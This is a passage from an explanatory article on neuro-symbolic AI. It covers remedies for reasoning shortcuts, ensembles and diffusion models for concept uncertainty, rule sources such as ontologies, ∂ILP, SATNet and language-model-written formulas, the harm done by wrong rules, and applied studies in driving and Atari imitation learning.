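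Entropy maximisation requires even fewer resources. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. The method rewards the network for using all the concepts about equally often across a batch of images. If a network classifies ten digits as only five different ones, the entropy of its average output is at most ln 5, or 1.61, when it could be ln 10, or 2.30. Swapping two concepts leaves the entropy unchanged, so the method can't prevent swaps. The reward is also misleading when some concepts are rare, such as pedestrians on a motorway. On BDD-OIA, entropy maximisation raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4% to 48.1% and its action score to 72.1%. Combining it with concept labels gave a concept score of 61.7%.

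### Reading each object separately

A shared network that reads each digit separately cannot assign the digits of a pair jointly. In three-bit XOR, this cuts the 65,536 possible concept assignments to one without any concept labels. The network can swap 0 and 1 only for all three bits at once, which always changes the XOR, whereas swapping just two bits would leave it unchanged. This explains why the 2023 experiments found no shortcuts on this task when the network processed each bit separately.

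Processing each object separately requires knowing which part of the input shows which object. For street scenes, this takes either human-drawn boxes around the objects or a detector, which makes its own mistakes. Separate processing also cannot stop a network from confusing two properties of the same object, such as its colour and its shape.

It was not enough for MNIST-EvenOdd, where the training pairs let a network swap even and odd digits, so Marconato and colleagues combined it with the other remedies. The table gives concept F1 scores in percent, averaged over ten runs.

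| Added remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No remedy worked on its own for any system. Combining concept labels with entropy maximisation nearly solved the problem for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks but not for the semantic loss, probably because that method's separate network for predicting labels gives it more freedom.

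### Why independent concepts hide the ambiguity

If developers cannot remove an ambiguity, they can try to make the system report it. If a network may have swapped pedestrians and red lights, its predictions should be uncertain for both but still confident for green lights. Most neuro-symbolic systems can't represent this uncertainty because they treat the concepts as independent given the image.

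In the last section's example, two bits have an XOR of 1, and the readings (0,1) and (1,0) should each get a probability of 0.5. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the first and second bits are 1. Independence means that

P(0,1) = (1 − p)q, P(1,0) = p(1 − q), P(0,0) = (1 − p)(1 − q), P(1,1) = pq.

The label excludes (1,1), so *pq* must be 0, which means *p* or *q* is 0. If *p* = 0, then P(1,0) is 0, and if *q* = 0, then P(0,1) is 0. So no choice of *p* and *q* splits the probability between the two valid readings.

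Training makes this worse by amplifying small accidental differences in the network's starting point. The probability of the correct label is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and its slopes in p and q are both zero at p = q = 0.5. If the network starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the slopes are 0.2 and −0.2, so training raises p and lowers q until the network is certain of (1,0). If it starts at p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, it becomes certain of (0,1). The loss is zero only at these two end points, so a network that has reached the wrong one has no downhill path to the other.

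van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved general versions of these points. The usual losses push independent networks towards overconfidence, and their minima are usually disconnected. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), by the same group, extended the argument to shortcuts and showed that for most rule sets an independent model cannot represent the ambiguity they cause.

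Assuming independence keeps inference fast because the probability of any combination is a product of separate numbers, which is the form that compiled circuits use. A network that gave every combination its own probability would soon need far too many outputs. The assumption also does no harm in full MNIST addition with a shared reader, where there is no ambiguity to express.

There are options between these extremes, and Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice that neuro-symbolic AI does not require. In DeepProbLog, two concepts can depend on a shared cause, as the two calls did in the alarm example:

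```
0.5::first_is_one.
c1 :- first_is_one.
c2 :- \+ first_is_one.
```

The sign `\+` means "not", so exactly one of `c1` and `c2` holds in every possible world, each with probability 0.5. A network could supply this probability, but the programmer has to foresee which concepts might be confused.

### Ensembles that disagree

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, avoid this by training several concept extractors and averaging their outputs. Suppose one extractor classifies both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, and another classifies both as pedestrians. For an image of a pedestrian, the average gives each concept a probability of 0.5. The label remains certain because both extractors' outputs lead to `stop`. The green light concept also remains certain because both extractors identify it correctly.

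Their method, bears, trains the extractors one after another. Extractor *t* maximises

log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ · KL(pₜ ‖ average of p₁ … pₜ) + γ₂ · H(pₜ).

The KL term measures how far the extractor's concept probabilities are from the average so far, so it rewards disagreement. H is the entropy of the extractor's output, and the developer sets the two weights γ. Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors, but five to ten were enough in the experiments.

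The usual test is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. A network that is always 95% confident but right 40% of the time has an error of 55%. MNIST-Half is a version of MNIST addition with a few sums of the digits 0 to 4, in which a network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get every sum right. On this dataset, bears cut the concept calibration error from about 70% to 36–38% for DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. An ordinary ensemble, without the term that encourages members to disagree about the concepts, left it at 64–69%. On BDD-OIA, bears reduced DeepProbLog's error from 84% to 58%.

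Knowing which concepts are uncertain also reduces the number of labels needed. In a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues gave DeepProbLog ten labelled red squares, then requested labels for the objects with the most uncertain predictions. Concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests with bears, but levelled off at around 75% without it, no better than choosing objects at random.

### Filling in concepts step by step

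van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, use a single network that predicts concepts in several steps. At the start every concept is masked, meaning unknown. The network predicts all of them independently, keeps some of the values and masks the rest again, then predicts the masked ones given those it has kept.

In the XOR example, NeSyDM first gives each concept a probability of 0.5. If it keeps a 0 for the first concept, it can use that 0 in the next step to predict a 1 for the second with certainty. The outcome is (0,1) half the time and (1,0) the other half, and never (0,0) or (1,1). Because each step still treats the concepts as independent, NeSyDM can reuse the fast inference methods built on that assumption.

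The training data don't include the true concepts, so NeSyDM samples likely concepts that agree with the label and masks some of them. The loss trains it to restore the masked concepts, to predict each part of the label from partly masked concepts, and to spread probability over the sets of concepts that fit the label. To answer a question, NeSyDM samples several sets of concepts, applies the rules to each, and takes the most common result.

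The table shows van Krieken and colleagues' comparison, in percent. Concept quality is accuracy on the two MNIST tasks and F1 on BDD-OIA.

| Task | Measure | DeepProbLog | DeepProbLog with bears | NeSyDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | concept quality | 42.8 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| | calibration error | 69.4 | 36.8 | 4.6 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | concept quality | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20.3 |
| | calibration error | 81.0 | 28.8 | 2.6 |
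| BDD-OIA | concept quality | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| | calibration error | 38.9 | 16.0 | 18.9 |

NeSyDM is far better calibrated on the digits, but bears is slightly better on the real photographs. The MNIST results depend on a version of the entropy term that needs a compiled circuit. With a simpler version, the calibration errors were 37.9% and 20.9%. Neither method removes the ambiguity. On MNIST-EvenOdd, NeSyDM got almost none of the sums right for digit pairs missing from training.

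NeSyDM still scaled to large problems despite its extra expressiveness. On the 30 by 30 Warcraft maps, it found a shortest path 97.4% of the time, while A-NeSI with REINFORCE averaged 67.6%. However, NeSyDM needs either rules that compile into an efficient circuit or labels that split into parts, such as the tiles of a path, because otherwise sampling rarely finds a correct answer.

### Checking a task before training

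Developers can look for shortcuts before they train anything. The counting tool countrss, from the last section, estimates how many there are, and uses an approximate counter with a guaranteed error margin for larger tasks. Takemura and colleagues instead ask whether any exist. Their method writes each training constraint as a line of answer set programming, such as

```
:- value(n0,V0), value(n3,V3), V0+V3 != 3.
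```

which rejects any assignment where outputs n0 and n3 do not add up to 3. The program first checks that the intended meanings satisfy all the lines, then excludes them and searches for another solution. If it finds none, the task has no shortcuts among the meanings it searched.

If the search finds a shortcut, a repair program fixes the meaning of an output on which the shortcut and the intended solution differ, then repeats the search. In the last section's puzzle, four outputs stood for the digits 0 to 3, and eight solutions fitted. Fixing the first output as 0 forces the last to be 3 and leaves two solutions. Fixing the second as 1 leaves only the correct one. Each fix requires asking a person what the output means. Each answer names one of *r* concepts, so *m* answers can separate at most rᵐ solutions. With four concepts, separating eight solutions therefore takes at least two questions.

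MNIST-EvenOdd also needs only two fixes, one for an even digit and one for an odd digit, because the sums link all the even digits to one another and all the odd digits to one another. Such counts apply only to networks that reach the lowest possible loss. DeepProbLog with concept labels alone did not reach it on this task in the 2023 experiments, where its label score was 84.9%. For BDD-OIA, the repair program had to fix all 21 concepts, and for its computer-generated counterpart it failed within 100 rounds, though both results come from a few made-up examples.

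Developers without concept labels can train several models to high accuracy on the task labels and compare the concepts they learn. If the concepts differ, at least one model has learned a shortcut, but this check can miss a shortcut that all the models share.

### Choosing a remedy

The survey's advice depends on which confusions would do harm. If a car must stop for any obstacle, its system doesn't need to identify the kind of obstacle, so that ambiguity can stay. The system does have to distinguish pedestrians from red lights, which justifies labelling those two concepts or adding a task that separates them. Prototypes can reduce the number of labels needed if the concepts cluster well. Processing each object separately is worthwhile whenever the input divides into objects, since it needs no concept labels.

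If a network merges concepts, entropy maximisation or contrastive learning can separate them. Developers can then rename swapped concepts by comparing the outputs with a few labelled examples. Renaming cannot repair a merge, because an output that means both "3" and "5" has no correct name.

Combining remedies helped on MNIST-EvenOdd, but some of them conflict. Smoothing is an easy way to reduce overconfidence by keeping concept probabilities away from 0 and 1. Concept labels push those probabilities towards 0 and 1, and reconstruction also needs definite concepts to redraw an image, so no network can fully satisfy both smoothing and either of these remedies.

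## Where does the domain knowledge come from, and what if it is wrong?

All the remedies for shortcuts assume that someone has already written correct rules, which is a demanding assumption outside arithmetic. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) call writing rules a key bottleneck because an expert has to do it by hand. This difficulty is known as the knowledge acquisition problem. Recent software makes neuro-symbolic systems easier to build, but the user still has to supply the logic.

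### One rule and its exceptions

Bortolotti and colleagues use the rule that a car can move forward when the light is green and the road is clear. As a formula, this becomes

(green and clear) → forward.

The formula makes driving compulsory, whereas the English sentence only permits it. Of the eight combinations of the three yes-or-no variables, the formula excludes only the one in which the light is green, the road is clear and the car stands still. That combination is sometimes correct, because a driver at a green light has to wait if an ambulance is coming from the side.

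The formula also allows the car to drive through a red light on a blocked road, which is one of the seven remaining combinations. Adding the converse, forward → (green and clear), excludes this and leaves four combinations. But then the car can never move on a road without traffic lights, where `green` is always false. The rule's author has to add a concept for "there is a traffic light", then others for a broken light, an officer waving cars through, and a siren. Each new concept needs its own rule, and the network has to learn to recognize it. The rule for addition has no exceptions, so MNIST addition never tests this work of adding concepts and rules.

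### Reusing an ontology

In some fields, experts have written down much of what they know in an ontology, a formal vocabulary with constraints on how its terms relate. Most ontologies use description logic, a family of restricted versions of first-order logic that keep reasoning manageable. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) compiles such an ontology into a circuit of the kind that DeepProbLog uses.

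Their example is a program that reads biographies of musicians and extracts who influenced whom. Its ontology has two classes, artists and record labels, and nothing can belong to both. Artists can be signed to labels, but only an artist can influence an artist. A separate database, drawn from Wikidata, records that Fugazi and The Smiths are artists and that Dischord Records is a label.

The compiler gives the circuit an input for each part of the ontology, such as "the subject is an artist" or "the relation is influence". The circuit outputs 1 if a combination of inputs is consistent with the ontology and 0 if it is not. In a simplified version, let *r* be the probability that the relation is influence, and *s* and *o* the probabilities that the subject and the object are artists. The circuit for the influence rule is then

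r · s · o + (1 − r).

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.34 to the claim that Dischord Records influenced The Smiths. The subject is a record label, so s = 0, and the circuit returns 0.34 × 0 × 1 + 0.66 = 0.66, the probability that the extracted information is consistent with the ontology.

Developers can use the circuit as a final layer, which makes inconsistent predictions impossible, or as a semantic loss, which only discourages them. Lazzari and colleagues report that both versions performed about as well as ordinary networks or better, with more consistent predictions. The circuit also works as a plain reasoner, and on a graphics processor with a lot of data, it ran up to about 1,000 times faster than existing description logic reasoners. Sampling from it produces descriptions of imaginary entities that are consistent with the ontology, which can serve as test data.

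The speed comes only after compilation, which can itself take a lot of computation. Description logic also cannot express everything that a Prolog program can, and it has no natural way to write the addition rule. Compilation also does not check whether the ontology is right. In everyday speech a record label can influence a band, so the rule holds only because the ontology's authors defined influence as a relation between artists. If a user wanted the everyday meaning, the system would reliably reject correct answers.

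### Learning rules from examples

Where no ontology exists, a program can try to find the rules itself. Inductive logic programming starts from background facts and labelled examples, and searches for rules that derive all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Popper, described earlier as searching for rules about CLEVR scenes, is one such system. The method can learn from few examples, but in its traditional version a single mislabelled example can make the intended rules impossible to find.

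Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, made the search for rules differentiable. Their system, ∂ILP, generates every rule that fits a template. Each candidate definition of a predicate is a pair of these rules. The system gives each definition a learnable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose two candidate definitions of "even" have scores of 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If only the first derives a positive example, one round of deduction gives that example a value of 0.88. The loss is −ln 0.88, or 0.13, and gradient descent reduces it by raising the first score further. The system repeats the deduction for a fixed number of rounds, so it can learn rules that refer to themselves.

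Given only zero, the successor relation and the numbers up to 10, ∂ILP learned this definition of even numbers:

```
even(X) :- zero(X).
even(X) :- even(Y), plus_two(Y, X).
plus_two(X, Y) :- succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y).
```

The system invented the helper predicate for adding two itself; the readable name was added here only for clarity. Since the rules contain no particular numbers, they hold for numbers of any size. An ordinary neural network trained on a similar task, divisibility by three, failed on numbers outside its training range.

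∂ILP found a correct program for all 20 of its test tasks, while Metagol, a leading traditional system, found one for 17. But with random starting scores, only 48.5% of ∂ILP's runs solved the even-number task above and only 10% solved divisibility by three, so Evans and Grefenstette recommend running it perhaps 100 times and keeping the run with the lowest training loss. When they swapped 10% of the positive and negative examples, ∂ILP's error stayed at or very near zero on five of six tasks. With 20% swapped, the mean squared error ranged from 0.005 to 0.17.

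The template still contains a good deal of human knowledge, because the user specifies how many helper predicates there are and what form their rules take. Each rule has exactly two conditions, and no predicate can have more than two arguments, which excludes `addition(X, Y, Z)`. These limits save memory. ∂ILP scores pairs of rules, so two templates that generate 100 and 200 rules need 20,000 scores, and Evans and Grefenstette did not try the larger standard datasets because of the memory required. They did connect the system to handwritten digits, but through a classifier already trained to read them, so the system learned new rules but not new concepts.

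### A learnable solver

SATNet (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) seemed to learn both at once. It is a network layer built around maximum satisfiability, or MAXSAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that as many clauses as possible, such as "a or not b", are satisfied. A table records which variables occur in each clause, with 1 for a plain variable, −1 for a negated one and 0 for an absent one. Normally a person fills in the table. In SATNet the entries are real numbers that training adjusts like any other weights, so the layer learns its own constraints.

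True-or-false assignments have no useful slope, so SATNet replaces each variable with an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions. One fixed arrow *t* stands for "true". The probability that variable *v* is true depends on the angle between the two:

P(v is true) = arccos(−v · t) / π.

The probability is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The layer holds the arrows of the known variables fixed and turns the others, one at a time, until they stop moving. Wang and colleagues derived a formula for the gradient at the final position, so training doesn't have to store the intermediate steps.

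The main test of SATNet was Sudoku, with each board encoded as 729 variables, one for each possible digit in each cell. SATNet was trained on 9,000 puzzles with their solutions but was not given the rules, and it then solved 98.3% of new puzzles. In the visual version, the given digits were MNIST images, which a convolutional network read before passing its output to SATNet. This system solved 63.2% of boards. Wang and colleagues took 74.8% as the ceiling, because the boards had 36.2 given digits on average, and a network that reads 99.2% of digits correctly gets all of them right 0.992^36.2 = 74.8% of the time.

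### The leaked labels

The visual result depended on a mistake in the training setup, identified in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2020). The training loss compared all 81 cells of SATNet's output with the solved board, including the cells given in the puzzle. This is harmless when the puzzle consists of plain numbers, because SATNet copies the given digits unchanged and they always match.

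In the visual puzzle, a convolutional network reads the given digits from images. If it reads an 8 as a 3, SATNet copies the 3 to its output, where the loss compares it with the 8 in the solution, and the error passes straight back to the convolutional network. In effect, every image of a given digit was labeled, for a total of about 326,000 labels over the 9,000 boards. The system first learned to read digits by ordinary supervised training and only then learned Sudoku.

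Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss and reran the original code. Accuracy on plain puzzles stayed at 97.6%, but accuracy on visual puzzles was 0% in both training and testing, and the convolutional network never read digits better than chance. Even when the given cells stayed in the loss and leaked the digit labels, eight of ten runs with different random starting weights failed completely. The other two reached 93.2% and 91.7% on the training boards. In those two runs, board accuracy stayed at zero for the first few passes over the data, while the convolutional network learned the digits from the leaked labels.

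They also proposed a much easier test, in which the system sees one MNIST digit and must learn which of ten outputs to switch on. A network with two plain layers in place of SATNet averaged 72.1% accuracy. SATNet averaged only 15% to 20% when the convolutional network had the highest learning rate tried, whatever the SATNet layer's learning rate. Careful tuning of the learning rates, the optimizer and the output layer raised the average to 99.1%, but none of the settings worked for visual Sudoku. Chang and colleagues concluded that a system can have a gradient at every step and still be unable to learn its concepts from final answers, and this applies beyond SATNet.

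### Learning Sudoku without digit labels

Sudoku's rules apply equally to all nine digits, so the information about which image is a 7 has to come from the labels on the empty cells. If a row has eight given images and one empty cell labelled 7, the images show the other eight digits. Across many boards, such clues determine every digit, but only for a learner that partly understands the rules, and it can't learn the rules without reading the digits.

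Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, broke this circle by first using a network called InfoGAN to group similar-looking images into nine clusters without labels, with about 95% accuracy. SATNet then learned the rules on the clusters while a special loss matched each cluster to a digit. This system solved 64.8% of boards, close to the 66.5% that the original design reached with the leak. The system needed clusters at least about 88% accurate, and four of ten InfoGAN runs fell short.

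Topan and colleagues also traced SATNet's frequent failures to a programming bug and to the way the code returned its predictions for the given cells. Fixing both made training stable. They also showed that 74.8% was not a strict upper limit, because the SATNet layer can sometimes correct a misread digit, as the solver does in NeurASP.

A network with no solver did better. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) used a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, that updates its guess for every cell 32 times in training and 64 times in testing. Its loss covered only the empty cells. The table compares results on the same visual boards, each with 31 to 42 given digits.

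| System | Digit labels in training? | Boards solved |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet, as Wang and colleagues published it | yes, through the leak | 63.2% |
| SATNet without the leak | no | 0% |
| SATNet with clustering | no | 64.8% |
| Recurrent transformer | no | 93.5% |

On harder boards with 17 to 34 given digits, the transformer solved 75.6% and SATNet with clustering solved none. However, the transformer learns no explicit rules that a person could check or reuse, and SATNet's learned table is not much better. A later attempt to extract rules from the table worked on 4 by 4 grids, but on full grids it produced hundreds of thousands of clauses that no solver could handle.

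Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) recovered the exact rules in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*. Their network outputs a cost for every pair of values in every pair of cells, with a high cost for values that shouldn't occur together. Training measures how well the costs predict each cell from the others, which needs no solver. But the evidence on a completed board is redundant. If a 7 elsewhere in the row already rules out a 7 in a cell, a second 7 elsewhere in its box adds nothing, and the box constraint gets no gradient. So the method hides a random share of the other cells at each step, which forces the network to learn each constraint separately.

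After training, the program goes through the costs from highest to lowest and turns each into a strict prohibition if no training board contains that pair of values. This produced prohibitions for all 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, and for no others. An exact solver then solved every plain test puzzle. On a set of extremely hard puzzles, the method reached 100% accuracy after training on ten boards (each in 100 rearranged versions), while a purely neural model trained on 1,000 boards reached 55%. The method needs so few boards partly because it looks only for pairwise constraints, and Sudoku's rules concern pairs of cells.

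On visual Sudoku puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits, Defresne and colleagues solved 92.1 to 93.4% of boards. The network read every given digit correctly on only about 70% of them, and the solver repaired most of the rest. Their paper is inconsistent about whether this test included digit labels. Repair works better when people supply the rules. *Casper* (2026), a layer that forbids repeated digits in any of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, helps its pipeline recover from almost 95% of digit-reading errors on the SATNet boards.

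### Rules written by language models

Most experts can describe their rules in ordinary language even if they can't write logic. Bortolotti and colleagues had language models translate such descriptions into formulas. The model receives the description and a list of variable names and meanings, then writes the formula directly or writes a short Python program that generates it. If the formula has a syntax error, the model receives the error message and tries again. A compiler then turns the formula into a circuit, which developers use as a final layer that enforces the formula or as a semantic loss.

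Bortolotti and colleagues gave the model the concepts in advance because they wanted to test only the translation, and because earlier work had found that open-weight models often struggle to identify the right symbols in data. For the car, the model gets `green`, `clear` and `forward`, and doesn't have to identify sirens as relevant.

They scored each formula by comparing the combinations it allows with those that a human-written formula allows. Suppose the human formula is "forward exactly when green and clear", which allows four combinations, and the model writes only (green and clear) → forward, which allows seven. The seven include all four correct combinations, so recall is 1, precision is 4/7, or 0.57, and F1 is 0.73. Low recall is more serious than low precision because a strict layer can never output a combination that its formula excludes. The score doesn't measure whether the human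 formula was right about traffic.

The new benchmark covers 18 tasks, including digit arithmetic, Sudoku and road scenes. The study tested only open-weight models, and they differed widely. The table shows averages over prompts and output formats, with detailed task descriptions.

| Model | F1 | Formulas with syntax errors |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.79 | 7.8% |
| gemma4-31b | 0.71 | 3.9% |
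| qwen3-32b | 0.66 | 14.4% |
| qwen3-8b | 0.37 | 30.6% |
| gemma3-27b | 0.04 | 55.6% |

Detailed descriptions also raised the average F1 from 0.33 to 0.46, so a user who can state the rules precisely gets better formulas. Asking for Python code that used a constraint library gave 0.58, while asking for the raw solver format gave 0.36. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.96 on logic puzzles written around a known formula, but 0.32 on a collection of combinatorial problems from varied sources.

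Bortolotti and colleagues then trained classifiers with the generated formulas, using the output format and prompt style that had worked best. gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of them allowed exactly the same combinations as the human version. Of the two smaller models in this test, one failed on six tasks and the other on seven. Classifiers with gpt-oss-120b's formulas scored on average 0.03 lower on F1 than those with the human formulas. Faulty logic can't explain all of this gap. On one task the score fell by 0.09 although the formulas were equivalent, perhaps because of random variation or a circuit with a different shape.

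### When a rule is wrong

In the same experiments, formulas that allowed too much did less harm than one that allowed too little. In the Warcraft route task, two models wrote formulas that allowed 1.75 times as many combinations as the correct one, and the F1 score fell by only 0.01 and 0.03. The network can learn from the training data to avoid outputs that the formula should have excluded, at least for inputs like those it was trained on. On a task with coloured shapes, qwen3-8b wrote a formula that allowed only 2% of the valid combinations, and the score fell by 0.11, from 0.81. The network cannot learn to produce valid outputs that the layer excludes, however much data it is trained on.

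A strict rule can do harm even when perception is excellent. Take the formula (green and clear) → forward, and let an ambulance approach from the side. Suppose the network outputs 0.95 for `green`, 0.95 for `clear` and 0.05 for `forward`, all of which are right. The correct combination has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, but the formula excludes it. The layer sets it to zero and rescales the rest:

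| Remaining combination | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| green, clear, forward | 0.045 | 0.32 |
| green, not clear, not forward | 0.045 | 0.32 |
| not green, clear, not forward | 0.045 | 0.32 |
| the other four together | 0.007 | 0.05 |

The car must now drive in front of the ambulance, report a clear road as blocked, or report a green light as red. The probability that it drives rises from 0.05 to 0.35.

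Training on such scenes makes the learned concepts less accurate. Under the DeepProbLog version of the rule, `forward :- green, clear.`, the label "stop" is possible only if the light is not green or the road is not clear. If the network gives both concepts a probability of 0.95, "stop" has a probability of 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, and the probability that the light is green given "stop" is 0.95 × 0.05/0.0975 = 0.49. This is the training target for `green`, so training lowers the network's output from 0.95 on an image of a green light. Rare exceptions such as ambulances only add noise, but if an exception is common, the network learns to treat a siren, or whatever else marks the exception, as evidence of a red light, which improves its decisions on the training data.

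Reasoning shortcuts arise only when the rules are ambiguous, but this error can occur even when the rules would otherwise determine every concept, because the correct concepts no longer give the lowest loss.

### Rules that can be broken

One way to handle a rule that may be wrong is to use it as a semantic loss with an adjustable weight. Lazzari and colleagues recommend this softer form for imprecise ontologies. If the labels contradict the rule often enough, the network can follow the labels and accept the penalty. The developer has to choose the weight, and the network is not guaranteed to satisfy the rule at test time.

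Probabilistic logic can instead state how reliable the rule is:

```
0.9::normal.
forward :- green, clear, normal.
```

The rule now applies in 90% of cases. With the label "stop", the target for `green` becomes 0.73 instead of 0.49, because the label may now be due to an abnormal situation. Training can also estimate the 0.9 from data, as it did for the share of random labels in MNIST addition. However, the car's probability of moving forward can't exceed 0.9, even on an empty road with a green light. The 0.9 is also the same for every scene, even when an ambulance is approaching.

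A network could supply the exception for each image:

```
forward :- green, clear, \+ exception.
```

This can represent the ambulance correctly, but it also lets the network fit every "stop" label by predicting an exception, without ever learning what a red light is. As counted in the section on shortcuts, a network that sees the whole scene can fit the labels of a two-concept rule like this one in 27 ways. With `exception` as a third concept, seven combinations of concept values lead to "stop", and the number of ways rises to 7⁷ = 823,543. To make `exception` mean what its name suggests, someone has to label examples of it or add rules about when it can occur, which again requires writing down the knowledge.

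## Has the combination worked outside small test problems?

People usually recommend neuro-symbolic systems on the grounds that they need less data, generalize better, obey rules and can explain their answers. Marra and colleagues still call the first two claims a research hypothesis. Testing those claims on a realistic task requires comparing the system with a good neural network trained on the same data without the rules. Some applied studies make this comparison, but many do not.

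### Driving scenes with 243 requirements

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds rules to a set of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. A network has to draw a box around each road user or traffic light and choose from 41 labels for what it is, what it is doing and where it is. The team wrote 243 rules by hand and kept only those that held for every labelled box. Of these, 214 forbid a pair of labels, such as a red and a green light on the same traffic light. Together, the rules reduce about 2.2 trillion possible label combinations to about 5 million. The team left out rules with exceptions, such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings", so the rules describe what a scene can look like, not what the car should do.

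The team trained six neural detectors without the requirements. At every cutoff they tried, more than 90% of the detectors' predictions broke at least one requirement. That figure overstates the number of absurd predictions, because a box with no labels breaks two requirements, and predictions broke about two on average. But all six detectors labeled some traffic lights as both red and green.

Giunchiglia and colleagues then used the requirements to add a fuzzy-logic penalty to the loss during training. If a network outputs 0.7 for "red" and 0.6 for "green", the rule against having both has a Łukasiewicz truth value of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the penalty is 0.3. After training, a solver corrected any prediction that broke a requirement. Correcting as few labels as possible lowered the accuracy of all six detectors. Accuracy did not fall when the solver gave priority to changing the labels that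 the detector usually gets wrong. Each correction took at most about a millisecond.

The table shows results for the detector that did best with both methods. Accuracy here is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector ranks its correct detections above its wrong ones.

| Version | Accuracy | Obeys the requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 30.78 | no, at least 92% of predictions break one |
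| With the penalty | 31.78 | no, hardly more often |
| With the correction | 30.78 | always |
| With both | 31.81 | always |

The correction produced all of the gain in compliance and the penalty nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The gain in compliance mattered more, since accuracy rose by only one point. That rise is uncertain because each figure is the best of several settings.

The gain in accuracy is larger when labels are scarce. In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024) trained a detector on different shares of the same labelled data.

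| Labelled data used | Network alone | Gödel penalty | Łukasiewicz penalty | Product penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 | 24.53 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 | 26.96 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 | 31.66 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 | 33.89 | 34.06 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 | 33.34 |

With 10% of the labels, the network trained with the Gödel penalty was almost as accurate as the plain network with 20%. With 20%, it came close to the plain network with 50%. So when labels were scarce, adding the requirements helped about as much as doubling the labelled data. With all the labels, the Gödel penalty made the network less accurate. The product operators, which gave better gradients than the Gödel ones in the traffic-rule tests described earlier, made almost no difference.

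The experiment was possible only because Stoian and colleagues found a way to compute the penalty with less memory. The standard method stores a number for every combination of box, rule and label, which they estimate would take more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory. Most of the rules mention only two of the 41 labels, so nearly all of these numbers are zero. Skipping the zeros reduced the memory needed to less than 25 gigabytes.

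### Learning games from a human player

Accuracy improved much more in *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* by Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026). Their system, GRAIL, learns three Atari games from recordings of how one person played and where they looked.

A network turns each frame into probabilities for statements such as `close(player, enemy)`. GRAIL multiplies each probability by a gaze score, which depends on how much of the player's predicted gaze falls on the objects involved. If 30% of the gaze falls on the player's own figure and 50% on the enemy, the gaze score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.585. Hand-written rules derive possible actions from these statements, and training adjusts the weights of the rules until the system's choices match the player's.

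The comparison included three neural networks that learn to copy the player directly from the pixels, two of which also use gaze. The table shows average scores over 50 runs.

| Game | Network without gaze | Better network with gaze | Rules without gaze | GRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 306 | 251 | 2,519 | 6,308 |
| Seaquest | 139 | 193 | 454 | 502 |
| Freeway | 29.7 | 29.0 | 24.6 | 30.0 |

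The rules raised scores greatly in two games. In Freeway, where all the methods scored near the maximum, the rules without gaze did worse than the networks. Gaze clearly helped in Asterix, though GRAIL's scores there varied by about 3,800 points either way. In Seaquest, any benefit from gaze was too small to distinguish from noise.

GRAIL also needed less data. Trained on 10% of the recordings, it outscored the version without gaze trained on all of them. The version without gaze got worse at Asterix when trained on more recordings, which Prabhakar and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the rules that experts wrote and the way the person played.

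To test generalization, the researchers trained the systems on Seaquest recordings with at most one object of each type, then with at most two. The networks scored below 200 in both cases, while the rule-based systems improved considerably with two objects. A rule about an enemy applies to any number of enemies, and the addition rule carried over to longer numbers for a similar reason.

In these comparisons, however, the neuro-symbolic systems had information about objects as well as rules. A separate program extracted the objects from each frame, and GRAIL's perception network trained on labels made from that program's output. The pixel networks had neither the rules nor these labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the rules and how much from the object locations.

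### Finding rules for events

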